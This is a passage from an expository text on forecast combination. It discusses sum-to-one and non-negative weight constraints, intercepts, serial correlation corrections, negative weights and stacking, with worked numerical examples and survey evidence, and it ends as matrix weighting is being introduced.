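In the scenario with errors of 1.02 and 6.18, each forecaster saw only a few of the predictors and forecast only its own part of the outcome. The best combination was therefore close to the sum of all the forecasts, with a weight of about one on each, which an average cannot reproduce. Non-negative weights that could add up to more than one had an error of 1.02, the same as unrestricted weights.

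## Weights that must sum to one

The weights in the best combination in that last scenario did not sum to one. The usual reason for requiring them to is that it keeps the combined forecast unbiased.

### The unbiasedness argument

The argument starts from the premise that every forecaster is unbiased, so that each forecast has the same average as the outcome. Call this average μ. A further premise is that the weights do not vary with the forecasts, which Claeskens and colleagues questioned. The last is that the combination has no intercept. If the weights sum to S, the combined forecast averages Sμ, so

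average combined error = (1 − S)μ

If the individual forecasts are unbiased, a combination whose weights sum to S has an average error of (1 − S)μ, where μ is the mean of the quantity being forecast. Making the weights sum to one therefore guarantees an unbiased combination, but is not necessary for one. If μ is zero, any weights give an unbiased combination. If μ is not zero, adding an intercept of (1 − S)μ removes the bias for any S.

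The argument also doesn't show that weights summing to one improve accuracy. A slightly biased combination can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its variance is low enough. When μ is zero, weights with a different sum can reduce the variance without adding bias.

### When the best weights sum to less or more than one

Suppose the outcome is a signal with mean zero and variance 1. Each of two forecasters reports the signal plus some noise, also with variance 1, and the two noises are independent of each other and of the signal. The simple average contains the whole signal plus the average of the two noises, so its mean squared error is 0.5. No other weights that sum to one do better. If each forecaster instead gets a weight of w, then

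mean squared error = (1 − 2w)² + 2w²

The first term is the part of the signal the combination misses, and the second is the noise it includes. The total is lowest at w = 1/3, where it equals 1/9 + 2/9, or about 0.33. The combination is still unbiased, and its error is a third lower than that of the average.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent parts, each with mean zero and variance 1, and each of two forecasters sees a different part and reports it. Weights of 1 and 1 reproduce the outcome exactly. The simple average misses half of each part, so its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible with weights that sum to one.

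One formula covers both examples. Let c be the simple average and e its error. For a quantity with mean zero, the best number to multiply c by is

k = 1 + Cov(e, c)/Var(c)

In the noise example, the covariance is −0.5 and the variance of c is 1.5, so k is 2/3 and the weights fall from 1/2 to 1/3. In the example with two parts, the covariance and the variance are both 0.5, so k is 2 and the weights rise to 1. A negative covariance means the average is too extreme, and a positive one means it is too cautious.

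The constraint would still not be optimal if the forecasters were better. In the noise example, half of the variance of each reported number is noise, so the best either forecaster can do alone is to halve the number, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. Averaging the two halved forecasts lowers the error to 0.375, but the best weights are now 2/3 each, which sum to 4/3 and bring the error back down to 0.33. The best weights sum to more than one because each forecaster halved the number to allow for the noise in a single report, and averaging cancels some of that noise, which leaves the average too small.

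Wenzel, in *The shrinkage approach in the combination of forecasts*, proved a general version of the noise example. If the forecasters are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated with the outcome, the best unrestricted weights are the best sum-to-one weights multiplied by

λ = E(y²) / (E(y²) + V)

Here E(y²) is the average squared outcome and V is the error variance of the best combination that sums to one. In the noise example, λ is 1/1.5, or 2/3. Users have to estimate E(y²), but if V is known, an estimate as low as half the true value still improves the forecast. Wenzel's factor is always below one because the assumption about the errors excludes cases like the two-part example, where each forecaster's error is the part of the outcome that the other one sees.

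### Granger and Ramanathan's three regressions

In their 1984 paper, Granger and Ramanathan compared three versions of the regression. Zou and colleagues list them under their original letters:

- Method A regresses the outcome on the forecasts, with no intercept and no constraint.
- Method B requires the weights to sum to one.
- Method C adds an intercept and leaves the weights free.

Methods A and B are closely related. Let **F** be the table of past forecasts, with one column per forecaster, and let S be the sum of the weights from method A. Then

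**w**(B) = **w**(A) − (S − 1) × (**F**′**F**)⁻¹**1** / (**1**′(**F**′**F**)⁻¹**1**)

Method B divides the amount by which the weights' sum exceeds one among the forecasters, according to the row sums of an inverted matrix. The Bates and Granger formula divides the weights themselves in much the same way.

The intercept in method C offsets the (1 − S)μ that appears when the weights do not sum to one. It also corrects any constant bias in the forecasts, but not a bias that changes over time. On the 1953 airline data, the simple average has a mean error of about −3.5. Adding this number to every combined forecast would, with hindsight, have lowered the mean squared error from 150 to 138.

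Method C can also be read as a sum-to-one combination with an extra forecaster, who always forecasts the same number and gets the remaining weight, 1 − S. In the noise example, the extra forecaster always forecasts zero and gets a third of the weight, as does each of the other two. In the example with two parts, the extra forecaster gets a weight of −1. Clemen's 1989 review describes Bordley's Bayesian version of the regression, which similarly interprets the intercept in terms of what the person combining the forecasts believed beforehand.

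Granger and Ramanathan tested the methods on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, and method C was the best both on the data used to fit the weights and on new data. It was bound to be the best on the fitting data because it is the least constrained method. Its result on new data is evidence in its favor, but it comes from only one series.

### The case for the constraint as a saving

Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restrictions can still make sense for prediction because they can make forecasts more efficient. The constraint doesn't have to be exactly right for this argument to hold. When Clemen combined forecasts of US gross national product from four econometric models, the restricted combination was slightly more accurate.

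Other tests from the 1980s also found small differences, mostly in favour of the constraint. In *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, Holden and Peel (1986) found that, for UK growth and inflation, a restricted combination of three econometric forecasts did better than both the unrestricted combination and the simple average. According to Clemen's review, Mills and Stephenson found that the constraint slightly improved forecasts of the UK money supply, while in Holmen's simulations of company earnings forecasts the unconstrained combination was slightly better. Holden and Peel later recommended including an intercept for bias but keeping the weights summing to one, a compromise that is not among Granger and Ramanathan's three methods.

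Estimation error would lead one to expect small differences. Method C requires estimating only two more numbers than method B, which adds about 2s²/T to the expected squared error, or about 7% of the minimum variance with 30 observations. The gain from the extra freedom depends on the forecasters' information, but the number of observations needed for that gain to exceed the added estimation error also depends on how predictable the outcome is. In the noise example, removing the constraint on the sum lowers the error by 0.17, and about two observations are enough for this gain to exceed the error added by estimating one more number. If the outcome also had an unforeseeable part with a variance of 4, the gain would still be 0.17, but the break-even point would rise to about 26 observations, or more than six years of quarterly data.

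Trenkler and Liski (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, a note with the same title as Clemen's paper, proposed using an F-test to decide whether to impose the constraint. For a single constraint, the F statistic is the increase in the sum of squared errors that the constraint causes, divided by the estimated error variance. The user imposes the constraint only if F is small. When the aim is accurate prediction, the usual threshold keeps the constraint somewhat too often. F averages about 2 when the constraint adds as much expected squared error as it removes, but a test at the 5% level rejects the constraint only when F is above roughly 4. The test would therefore keep the constraint more often than not until it added nearly four times as much error as it removed.

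### Why the sum matters more for trending series

The quantities in the two information examples vary around zero, but many economic series, such as prices and output, keep rising and have levels that are large compared with the forecast errors. For these series, the constraint barely reduces accuracy. If a price index is at 100 and V is 4, Wenzel's λ is 10,000/10,004, and the best unrestricted weights sum to 0.9996.

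Wenzel's test on 612 monthly series from the M-competition fits this. It combined forecasts from four smoothing methods, with weights estimated from the latest ten data points. Multiplying the signed weights by an estimate of λ improved the forecast in 299 series, slightly fewer than half. On average, the root mean squared error was 0.746 times the simple average's with the signed weights and 0.745 times with the adjusted ones.

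Signed weights did surprisingly better than the simple average, given only ten observations. One of the four methods was very inaccurate, which hurts the average. Each series also had only 18 points, one for each month ahead that the competition asked for, so the errors probably drifted steadily as the forecasts moved further from the last known value. Signed weights can cancel errors that drift together.

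On a trending series, requiring the weights to sum to one does little harm to accuracy, but weights with a different sum can cause large errors. Suppose an index has varied around 100, and a regression estimates an intercept of 10 and weights that sum to 0.9. The combination is unbiased when the index is at 100. If the index rises to 150 and the individual forecasts are unbiased, the combined forecast will be about 10 + 0.9 × 150 = 145, which is 5 too low, and the gap widens as the index keeps rising. A series that returns to its mean would not cause this problem.

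More generally, if eᵢ is forecaster i's error and wᵢ its weight, the error of a combination without an intercept is

combined error = (1 − S)y + Σ wᵢeᵢ

If the outcome can drift without limit, the combined forecast's error can too unless the weights sum to exactly one, even if every forecaster's own error stays small. Econometricians call a series integrated if its changes are stable but its level is not, and they call two such series cointegrated if some combination of them is stable. Clemen's review reports that in 1989 Hallman and Kamstra improved combinations for integrated series by building cointegrating restrictions into the weights.

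A regression on trending data estimates the sum very precisely because the level varies so much. But the next outcome is at the edge of the past data, where an error in the sum affects the forecast most. With a steady trend, leaving the sum free adds about 3s²/T to the expected squared error of the next forecast, three times as much as for a series without a trend. If the same weights were still used after another T periods, leaving the sum free would add about 27s²/T when the regression has an intercept.

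Combining forecasts of changes instead of levels avoids the conflict. One can subtract the last known value from the outcome and from every forecast, then estimate unconstrained weights for the changes. If these weights sum to S, the equivalent combination in levels gives the last known value a weight of 1 − S, so all the weights together still sum to one. The combination can then shrink or amplify the predicted changes as the data suggest, while still following the level of the outcome.

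### Diebold's serial-correlation result

Diebold made a different objection to unrestricted weights in 1988. They generally make the combination's errors correlated from one period to the next, even if no individual forecaster's errors are. This happens because the combined error includes the term (1 − S)y in the formula above, and most economic outcomes are correlated with their own recent values. When the weights sum to one, the term disappears and only a weighted average of the forecasters' uncorrelated errors remains.

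Serially correlated errors are a sign that a forecast ignores usable information, but such a forecast can still be more accurate than one whose errors are uncorrelated. Suppose that the signal in the noise example has a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value. With weights of 1/3, successive combined errors have a correlation of about 0.27, and the mean squared error is 0.33. Requiring the weights to sum to one changes them to 1/2, which removes the serial correlation but raises the mean squared error to 0.5.

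A forecaster can instead use the leftover information by adding a fraction of the last combined error to the next forecast. In this example, the best fraction is 0.27, which would lower the mean squared error from 0.33 to 0.31.

Diebold's result also assumes that the individual errors are not serially correlated. If they are, their weighted average usually will be too, even when the weights sum to one. Liu and Vasnev report that, on the airline data, the errors of exponential smoothing have a correlation of 0.77 with the previous month's errors, and the errors of the simple average have a correlation of about 0.54.

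### Correcting a combination with its own past errors

Liu and Vasnev's proposal is to keep the weights summing to one and deal with the serial correlation directly:

corrected forecast = combined forecast + γ × previous combined error

The correction adds an outcome and subtracts a forecast of it, so an unbiased combination stays unbiased. Liu and Vasnev suggest starting with γ = 0.5, as in the airline example. The idea goes back to Diebold's paper, though they note that few authors have pursued it.

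The correction's benefit depends on r, the correlation between successive combined errors. If the errors have mean zero and constant variance, the correction multiplies the mean squared error by 1 + γ² − 2γr. With γ = 0.5 this is 1.25 − r, so the correction helps only if r is above 0.25. For the airline data, the formula gives a factor of 0.71, and the actual factor was 0.69.

The factor γ can also be estimated from past errors, but this adds estimation error. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasters over 120 periods and found that the fixed value of 0.5 gave most of the benefit. When they made the errors much less persistent halfway through, the fixed correction raised the mean squared error after the change by 11%, and the estimated one raised it by 21%.

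Their main test uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table gives the root mean squared error of the corrected average with γ = 0.5, relative to that of the uncorrected average, for forecasts of the next quarter. The sample runs from 1969 to 2025, or from 1981 for inflation, and excludes the pandemic years 2020 to 2022.

| Variable | Using the previous quarter's error | Using an estimate of that error | Using the latest error already known |
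|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

The improvements in the first column are large, but nobody could have obtained them in real time. Forecasters answer the survey in the middle of a quarter, before the outcome for that quarter is published, so the previous error is not yet known. The second column replaces the missing outcome with the forecasters' average estimate for the current quarter, and only the unemployment forecasts still improve. The third uses the error from one quarter earlier, which is fully known, and every forecast gets worse. Smaller values of γ avoid most of this deterioration but improve the forecasts by at most about 1%.

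The delay in the data may explain much of this pattern. Suppose an unpredictable shock permanently shifts a variable's level each quarter. A forecaster who has data only up to the previous quarter will miss two shocks when forecasting the next quarter, one in the current quarter and one in the next. The preceding forecast also missed two shocks, including the current quarter's. Successive errors share one of their two shocks, so their correlation is 0.5 even if every forecaster used all the available data perfectly.

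If the previous error were already known, the correction would then multiply the root mean squared error by the square root of 0.75, or 0.87. The latest known error shares no shock with the next one, so adding half of it would multiply the root mean squared error by 1.12. Both numbers are close to those in the table for unemployment, GDP and industrial production. The serial correlation in the survey is therefore weak evidence that the average wastes information.

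The correction in the first column is also risky after a huge one-off error, because it carries that error into the next forecast. With the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022 included, the correction raises the root mean squared error for unemployment by 16%.

Liu and Vasnev also applied the correction to signed weights, using unemployment forecasts from six regular participants in the survey. From 2006 to 2019, the mean squared error was 0.156 for the simple average and 0.161 for the signed weights. Adding half of the previous error lowered these to 0.080 and 0.092. Estimating the weights and γ together, in a regression that allows for serially correlated errors, gave 0.083. Correcting each forecaster separately before averaging gave an error 21% above that of the simple average.

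These reductions are larger than shared shocks alone would produce. Some of the extra persistence may come from how Liu and Vasnev filled gaps in the survey, which was to reuse the same forecasters' earlier forecasts. They see the result as a partial answer to the forecast combination puzzle, because the corrected signed weights do better than the uncorrected average. But when the average is also corrected, it has the lowest error of these methods, so equal weights still outperform estimated ones.

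## Non-negative weights and forecasters whose errors move together

The Bates and Granger formula gives the less accurate of two forecasters a negative weight whenever their errors are correlated strongly enough. The negative weight moves the combined forecast away from that forecaster's own forecast.

### The condition for a negative weight

Let the first forecaster be the more accurate one. The Bates and Granger weight on the second is then

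1 − w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is positive, so the weight is negative when the covariance ρσ₁σ₂ exceeds σ₁², the error variance of the better forecaster. Dividing both by σ₁σ₂ gives the condition

ρ > σ₁/σ₂

Only the worse forecaster can get a negative weight, because a negative weight on the better one would require an error correlation above one. If the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, the worse forecaster's weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

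| Correlation | Weight on the better forecaster | Weight on the worse forecaster | Smallest variance | Restriction cost of non-negative weights | Restriction cost of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.871 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | −0.29 | 0.977 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 1.88 | −0.88 | 0.878 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

As the correlation rises, the smallest achievable variance increases to 1 at the threshold, where the worse forecaster is useless, and then falls. Above the threshold, the worse forecaster is useful again, provided its weight can be negative.

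### How the worse forecaster cancels shared error

Regressing the worse forecaster's error on the better one's gives a slope of ρσ₂/σ₁, which equals one at the threshold. This happens when the worse forecaster copies the better one and adds unrelated noise. Radchenko and colleagues note that such a copy deserves no weight.

Above the threshold, the worse forecaster exaggerates the better one's errors. With a correlation of 0.9 the slope is 1.08, so when the better forecast is too low by 1, the worse one is too low by 1.08 on average. If the worse forecast is the lower of the two, the outcome will therefore tend to be above both. The best combination uses this:

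combined forecast = f₁ + 0.29(f₁ − f₂)

If the better forecaster predicts inflation of 2.0% and the worse one predicts 1.6%, the combined forecast is about 2.1%. Convex weights cannot produce this forecast, because they keep the combination between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the worse forecaster's error is always 1.2 times the better one's, and weights of 6 on the better forecaster and −5 on the worse one cancel the error completely.

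A high correlation alone doesn't make a weight negative, though. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, as in the first row of the table, and then add to both errors a shock with a variance of 9 that neither forecaster could have foreseen. The variances become 10 and 10.44 and the covariance becomes 9.6, so the correlation rises to 0.94. But the threshold also rises, to 0.98, and the best weights are still 0.68 and 0.32. The shock changes both errors by the same amount, so the gap between the forecasts contains no information about it.

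The closer two forecasters are in accuracy, the more correlated their errors must be before a negative weight is optimal. If one forecaster's error standard deviation is only 2% larger than the other's, the correlation must exceed 0.98. This qualifies Radchenko and colleagues' conclusion that negative weights emerge from highly correlated forecasts with similar variances. Similar variances also make it hard to tell from a short record which forecaster should get the negative weight, or whether either should.

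With more than two forecasters, the condition involves all of them at once. Radchenko and colleagues derive it from the inverse of the covariance matrix, but it can also be stated as a regression. A forecaster's weight is negative when the slopes from regressing its error on the errors of all the others add up to more than one. This can happen even when no pair of forecasters is highly correlated. For example, if four forecasters have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, and a fifth has an error variance of 1.5 and a covariance of 0.3 with each of them, the four slopes add up to 1.2. The fifth forecaster's best weight is then slightly negative (−0.04), although its correlation with each of the others is only about 0.24.

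### What a bound on the weights is worth

Near the threshold, the best weight changes quickly with the correlation. In the table, the weight on the better forecaster rises from 0.92 to 1.88 as the correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.95. With 40 observations, an estimated correlation of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. If the variances are held fixed, a correlation of 0.87 gives a weight of 1.13, and a correlation of 0.93 gives a weight of 1.56.

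These swings look worse than they are, because the estimation cost is still only about s²/T, or 0.977/T at a correlation of 0.9.

The best convex weights at that correlation are 1 and 0, which give a variance of 1 instead of 0.977. Using the better forecaster alone therefore beats estimated signed weights on average when there are fewer than about 43 observations, or nearly eleven years of quarterly data. This comparison slightly overstates the constraint's advantage because it assumes the user knows which weights to choose. In practice, the convex weights are also estimates, and in some samples they give the worse forecaster a positive weight. Allowing for this lowers the break-even sample size to about 30.

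Equal weights avoid the error that comes from estimating weights, but they lose much more accuracy than non-negative weights do. Their variance at this correlation is 1.15, about 0.17 higher than with the best unrestricted weights. That increase is more than seven times the one from non-negative weights, and it grows with the correlation because averaging cancels less of the error while the forecasters still differ in accuracy. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to bound the weights, but they don't by themselves justify a simple average.

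In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose judging equal weights by how close the covariance matrix comes to having equal row sums, a condition Elliott derived in 2011. They call this the "Golden Criterion" and find that it approximately holds for one-month-ahead forecasts of US stock returns, but less so at longer horizons. When there is a large common shock, the row sums can be nearly equal even though the best weights are far from equal. In the example with the added shock, the row sums are 19.6 and 20.04, a difference of about 2%, but the best weights are still 0.68 and 0.32. A better reason to average forecasts of next month's stock returns is that returns are so unpredictable that estimating the weights would add a lot of error.

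### Non-negativity as a change to the covariance matrix

Investors face the same problem when they look for the portfolio of shares with the lowest risk. Returns take the place of forecast errors, and a negative weight means selling a share short. Forbidding short sales often reduces risk even when the portfolio with the lowest true risk contains large negative weights. To explain this, Jagannathan and Ma (2003) showed in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* that the constraint has the same effect as altering the estimated covariance matrix and then applying the usual formula that allows negative weights.

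To see why, take the best convex weights **w** and consider moving a tiny weight ε from the combination to forecaster i. The combined variance changes by about

2ε × (covariance of forecaster i's error with the combined error − combined variance)

For every forecaster already in the combination, the bracket must be zero, since otherwise a small shift in one direction or the other would lower the variance. For a forecaster with zero weight, the bracket must be zero or positive. Call its value λᵢ, and collect these values in a column **λ**. If λ₀ is the combined variance, then

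Σ**w** = λ₀**1** + **λ**

Now subtract λᵢ from every entry in forecaster i's row, and again from every entry in its column:

Σ̃ = Σ − (**λ1**′ + **1λ**′)

Because λᵢ is zero wherever the weight is positive, **λ**′**w** is zero and Σ̃**w** = λ₀**1**. When Σ̃ is invertible, the signed weights for Σ̃ satisfy exactly this condition, so they equal the constrained weights for the original matrix.

At a correlation of 0.9, the constrained combination uses only the better forecaster, so its variance is 1. The worse forecaster's covariance with it is 1.08, so λ for the worse forecaster is 1.08 − 1 = 0.08. Altering the matrix lowers the covariance from 1.08 to 1.00 and the worse forecaster's variance from 1.44 to 1.28. The Bates and Granger formula then gives the better forecaster a weight of (1.28 − 1)/(1 + 1.28 − 2) = 1. In effect, the constraint treats the worse forecaster's error as the better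 one's error plus uncorrelated noise.

This alteration is a kind of shrinkage, since it lowers the covariances that produced the negative weight. Those tend to be the largest in the estimated matrix, and the largest estimates are the most likely to be too high by chance, so lowering them can improve accuracy even when the constraint is wrong. If the true covariance in the example is 1.00 and the sample gave 1.08, the constraint corrects the overestimate, but if the true covariance is 1.08, the constraint raises the error variance by 0.023.

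Jagannathan and Ma report that, under the constraint, the sample covariance matrix performs as well as more elaborate estimates, including those based on factor models or daily data. They also proved that for normally distributed returns, the altered matrix is the most likely covariance matrix among those whose best weights are non-negative. The proofs contained an error that affected only portfolios that also had upper bounds on the weights, and Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang later corrected it in *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*. Zou and colleagues apply the equivalence to forecast combination, for unbiased forecasters and fixed weights.

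### Why convex weights drop many forecasters

The same calculation explains why so many convex weights are exactly zero. A forecaster gets a positive weight only if adding a little of its forecast to the combination of the others would lower the error variance. If σ_c is the standard deviation of that combination's error, forecaster i gets zero weight when its own error has a correlation above σ_c/σᵢ with the combination's error. This is the two-forecaster condition, with the combination in place of the better forecaster. With signed weights, such a forecaster would get a negative weight.

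Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (journal version 2015), explain the zeros through the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients and typically sets many of them to zero. When weights are non-negative and sum to one, their absolute values also sum to one, so adding the lasso penalty changes nothing and convex weights already solve a lasso problem. However, the user cannot adjust how many forecasters receive non-zero weight, because changing the strength of the penalty has no effect.

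A forecaster with a zero weight can still have useful information. At a correlation of 0.9, the worse forecaster gets a zero weight even though its forecasts would improve the combination if the weight could be negative. When two forecasters are nearly interchangeable, small changes in the data determine which one keeps a positive weight.

Candelon and Roccazzella (2024), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*, see the zero weights as an advantage. They argue that requiring non-negative weights excludes "noise forecasts", which do not help to predict the outcome on their own and enter the combination only because they improve the fit to past data. That is a fair description of many forecasters that receive negative weights estimated on short records, but not of the one in the example, which also lowers the expected error on new data.

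Candelon and Roccazzella also adapted the test of whether a forecaster adds anything to the others. Because weights cannot be negative, the estimate is exactly zero about half the time when the true weight is zero, so the test statistic needs to exceed only about 2.7 at the 5% level, instead of the usual 3.8. Among nine forecasts of euro-area inflation, the European Central Bank's had the largest weight on average before 2022. Once the data included 2022, its weight was no longer significantly above zero. The forecasts tended to be too high or too low together. Candelon and Roccazzella find this unsurprising, because forecasters probably compare their numbers with other published forecasts before releasing them.

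### Two tests on the European survey

The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. Conflitti and colleagues used the first 48 rounds, through 2010, to combine one-year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. They excluded anyone who had missed more than 25 rounds, which left 63 forecasters, and filled the remaining gaps with each forecaster's latest available answer. Each quarter, they estimated convex weights from the latest five years of data.

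This gave them at most 20 observations for 63 weights. Ordinary regression has no unique solution here, because many sets of signed weights fit the past data perfectly. The convex problem remains well defined. One to six forecasters kept a positive weight for GDP growth, and two to five did for inflation. The selected forecasters could change from one quarter to the next.

For inflation, the mean squared error was 0.77 with convex weights and 0.84 with equal weights, a reduction of about 8%. The difference of 0.07 had a standard error of 0.01. For GDP growth, convex weights did slightly worse, at 2.80 against 2.76, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Conflitti and colleagues also combined the forecasters' probability distributions, choosing the weights by the log score. Convex weights improved the average score by 0.24 for inflation and 0.01 for GDP growth, but only the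 inflation improvement was significant.

Conflitti and colleagues call the gains "rather modest" and suggest that the forecasts may have been too similar for the weights to matter much. But even with three times as many forecasters as observations, convex weights matched or beat equal weights, or came close. Estimation error would have made that impossible with weights that could be negative.

Radchenko and colleagues used the same survey up to the middle of 2018, added unemployment and two-year-ahead forecasts, and compared several ways of limiting negative weights. They tested the combinations on the last 16 quarters, re-estimating the weights each quarter from all the earlier data. The survey has about 100 forecasters, and the researchers dropped those with too few responses. They estimated each covariance from the quarters in which both forecasters had responded, or set it to zero if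 there were none.

The signed weights were extreme, ranging from about −30 to 25 for two-year-ahead GDP growth. At least 40% of them were negative for every variable and horizon. The table gives each combination's mean squared error relative to equal weights, so numbers below one are improvements.

| Task | Signed weights | Negative weights set to zero after estimation | Non-negative weights from the start | Limit on absolute weights, chosen from past data |
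|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year | 8.96 | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GDP growth, one year | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Unemployment, one year | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Inflation, two years | 3.81 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GDP growth, two years | 5.34 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Unemployment, two years | 4.63 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Weights that were allowed to be negative were less accurate than equal weights on five of the six tasks, sometimes with errors several times as large. Weights constrained to be non-negative during estimation were more accurate than equal weights on all six. Setting negative weights to zero after estimation and rescaling the rest was usually less effective than imposing the constraint during estimation, because the remaining weights had been estimated for use in combination with the negative ones.

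Dropping a forecaster with a negative weight and rescaling the other weights can give a less accurate combination than optimizing again without that forecaster. In a small example, forecasters A and B have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. Forecaster C exaggerates A's errors. C's errors have a variance of 2, a covariance of 1.2 with A's and none with B's. The best signed weights are 0.69 for A, 0.48 for B and −0.17 for C. A gets more weight than B because C's negative weight cancels part of A's error. Dropping C and rescaling gives A and B weights of 0.59 and 0.41, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.516. Optimizing again without C gives equal weights and a variance of 0.5.

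The last column of the table uses a looser constraint, which allows negative weights but limits their total by capping the sum of the absolute weights. Each quarter, Radchenko and colleagues chose the cap by its accuracy on the later part of the past data. Compared with strict non-negativity, this made a large difference for unemployment and little elsewhere. They also tried a single lower limit on every forecaster's weight, again chosen from past data, which did about as well as non-negativity. With dozens of forecasters, a lower limit of −0.5 allows a very large total negative weight, and fixing the limit there gave twice the error of equal weights for one-year-ahead inflation.

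The test period of sixteen quarters is short for such large differences, since it contains only four separate one-year periods and two separate two-year periods. Unemployment in the euro area fell throughout, so the gains for unemployment may depend partly on that decline. The failure of the signed weights is more convincing, because it is what one would expect from estimating dozens of weights from fewer than 75 quarters of incomplete data.

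Radchenko and colleagues expected negative weights to be useful in this survey because the outcome so often fell outside the range of all the forecasts, as it did in 83% of quarters for one-year-ahead GDP growth. But negative weights help only when the gaps between forecasters predict which side of the range the outcome will fall on. An unforeseen recession also puts the outcome outside the range, without making those gaps predictive.

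### The same constraint in stacking

Statisticians arrived at non-negative weights separately. In 1996, Breiman developed stacking for regression, which combines the predictions of several statistical models fitted to the same data. He estimated the weights by regressing the outcomes on cross-validated predictions, which each model makes for observations left out when it was fitted. Weights estimated from the models' fit to the data they were fitted on would favour the most complex model, since it fits that data best.

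Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, describe how Breiman came to require non-negative weights. The models all predict the same outcome, so their predictions are highly correlated, and unconstrained weights often overfit. Breiman first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, then chose non-negativity because it seemed to perform best. His explanation was that non-negative weights that sum to one keep the combination within the range of the individual predictions. The sum-to-one rule seemed to make little difference, and the weights added up to roughly one without it.

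That explanation is incomplete, since the best combination may lie outside the range. Shrinkage of the covariance matrix is a better explanation, because it also explains why the benefit should fade as data accumulate.

Chen and colleagues proved a related result for nested models, where each model contains all the terms of the one before it and at least three more. Under their conditions, a version of stacking with non-negative weights and a penalty on complexity has a strictly lower expected error than the single model a standard selection criterion would choose. The improvement is larger when the signal is weak relative to the noise. Their weights add up to less than one, and they found that forcing the sum to one can make the predictions worse. But the theorem compares combining models with selecting one, so it isn't evidence that non-negative weights are more accurate than signed ones.

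The constraint also matters less for some kinds of prediction. In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten (1999) tested stacking on classification, where the task is to choose the right category, and found that regressions with and without non-negative weights had almost the same error rates. One likely reason is that a classifier only needs to give the right category the highest score, so moderate errors in the weights often leave its choice unchanged.

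### When to keep a negative weight

Some negative weights correct for bias. Suppose two forecasters have uncorrelated errors with a variance of 1, but one forecasts too low by 3 on average and the other by 1. Minimising the mean squared error without an intercept gives the more biased forecaster a weight of −1/6, despite the zero correlation. The mean squared error is then 1.83, against 2 for the less biased forecaster alone. Removing the two biases first would make equal weights optimal and lower the error to 0.5. Radchenko and colleagues show that temporary biases have the same effect. If recent information suggests that both forecasters will err in the same direction, a negative weight can be best for that period even when it would not be on average.

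Once the biases are removed, dropping the worse of two forecasters gives more accurate forecasts than estimating its weight when the true weight is less than about one standard error below zero. In the running example with a correlation of 0.9, the worse forecaster's best weight is −0.29, and with 43 observations the standard error is also 0.29, so the two approaches are about equally accurate.

A simulation by Radchenko and colleagues fits this rule. They generated a series that tends to reverse direction, so that a high value usually precedes a low one, and combined two forecasts of it. One forecast repeated the last value, which works poorly for such a series and exaggerates the other forecast's errors. In their main case, the best weight on this forecast was −0.29, and with 30 observations the standard error was only 0.11. Setting the weight to zero raised the mean squared error from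 a minimum of 1.107 to 1.25. Across the series they tried, bounding the weight at zero was more accurate than leaving it unbounded only when the best weight was within about 0.1 of zero.

Radchenko and colleagues conclude that zero is an arbitrary bound and that users should choose a lower one from the data. In their main case, the best bound was −0.26, which gave an error of 1.123. This advice is less useful with only two forecasters because, as they prove, the best bound then equals the best weight under simple conditions, so anyone who knew the bound could use it as the weight without estimating anything. The approach has more to offer with many forecasters, because a single limit on all the weights is much easier to estimate than the weights themselves.

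A single estimate of the weight can be far from the true value. As with the F-test for the sum of the weights, a test at the 5% level keeps the bound too often if accuracy is the only aim, but that caution is reasonable when conditions may change. Suppose a user estimates a weight of 1.88 on the better forecaster while the correlation is 0.95, and the correlation then falls to 0.8. The error variance becomes 1.47, against 1.00 for the better forecaster alone. The opposite mistake, using the weight of 0.92 after the correlation has risen to 0.95, does less harm, giving a variance of 1.02 where 0.88 was possible.

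A negative weight is therefore safer to keep when it has a similar size in separate parts of the record and there is a reason why one forecaster would exaggerate the other's errors. In the reversing series, the reason is that repeating the last value always carries the latest movement forward. There is no such reason when two economists read the same data and sometimes disagree, even if their errors are highly correlated.

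## One weight per forecaster or one per forecaster and task

The weights so far have all been for a single task, but most forecasters predict more than one thing. The European Central Bank asks its panel to forecast growth, inflation and unemployment at rolling one-year and two-year horizons, which makes six tasks. Anyone combining the forecasts has to decide whether to give a forecaster the same weight on all six, and whether unemployment forecasts should affect the combined growth forecast.

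### Scalar, vector and matrix weights

Let p forecasters each predict m tasks, and write fⱼ(k) for forecaster j's forecast of task k. In these terms, scalar weighting, with one weight wⱼ per forecaster, is

combined forecast of task k = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(k)

and vector weighting, with a weight wⱼ(k) for each task, is

combined forecast of task k = Σⱼ wⱼ(k) fⱼ(k)

Matrix weighting also uses the forecasts of the other tasks. If wⱼ(k, l) is the weight of forecaster j's forecast of task l in the combined forecast of task k, then

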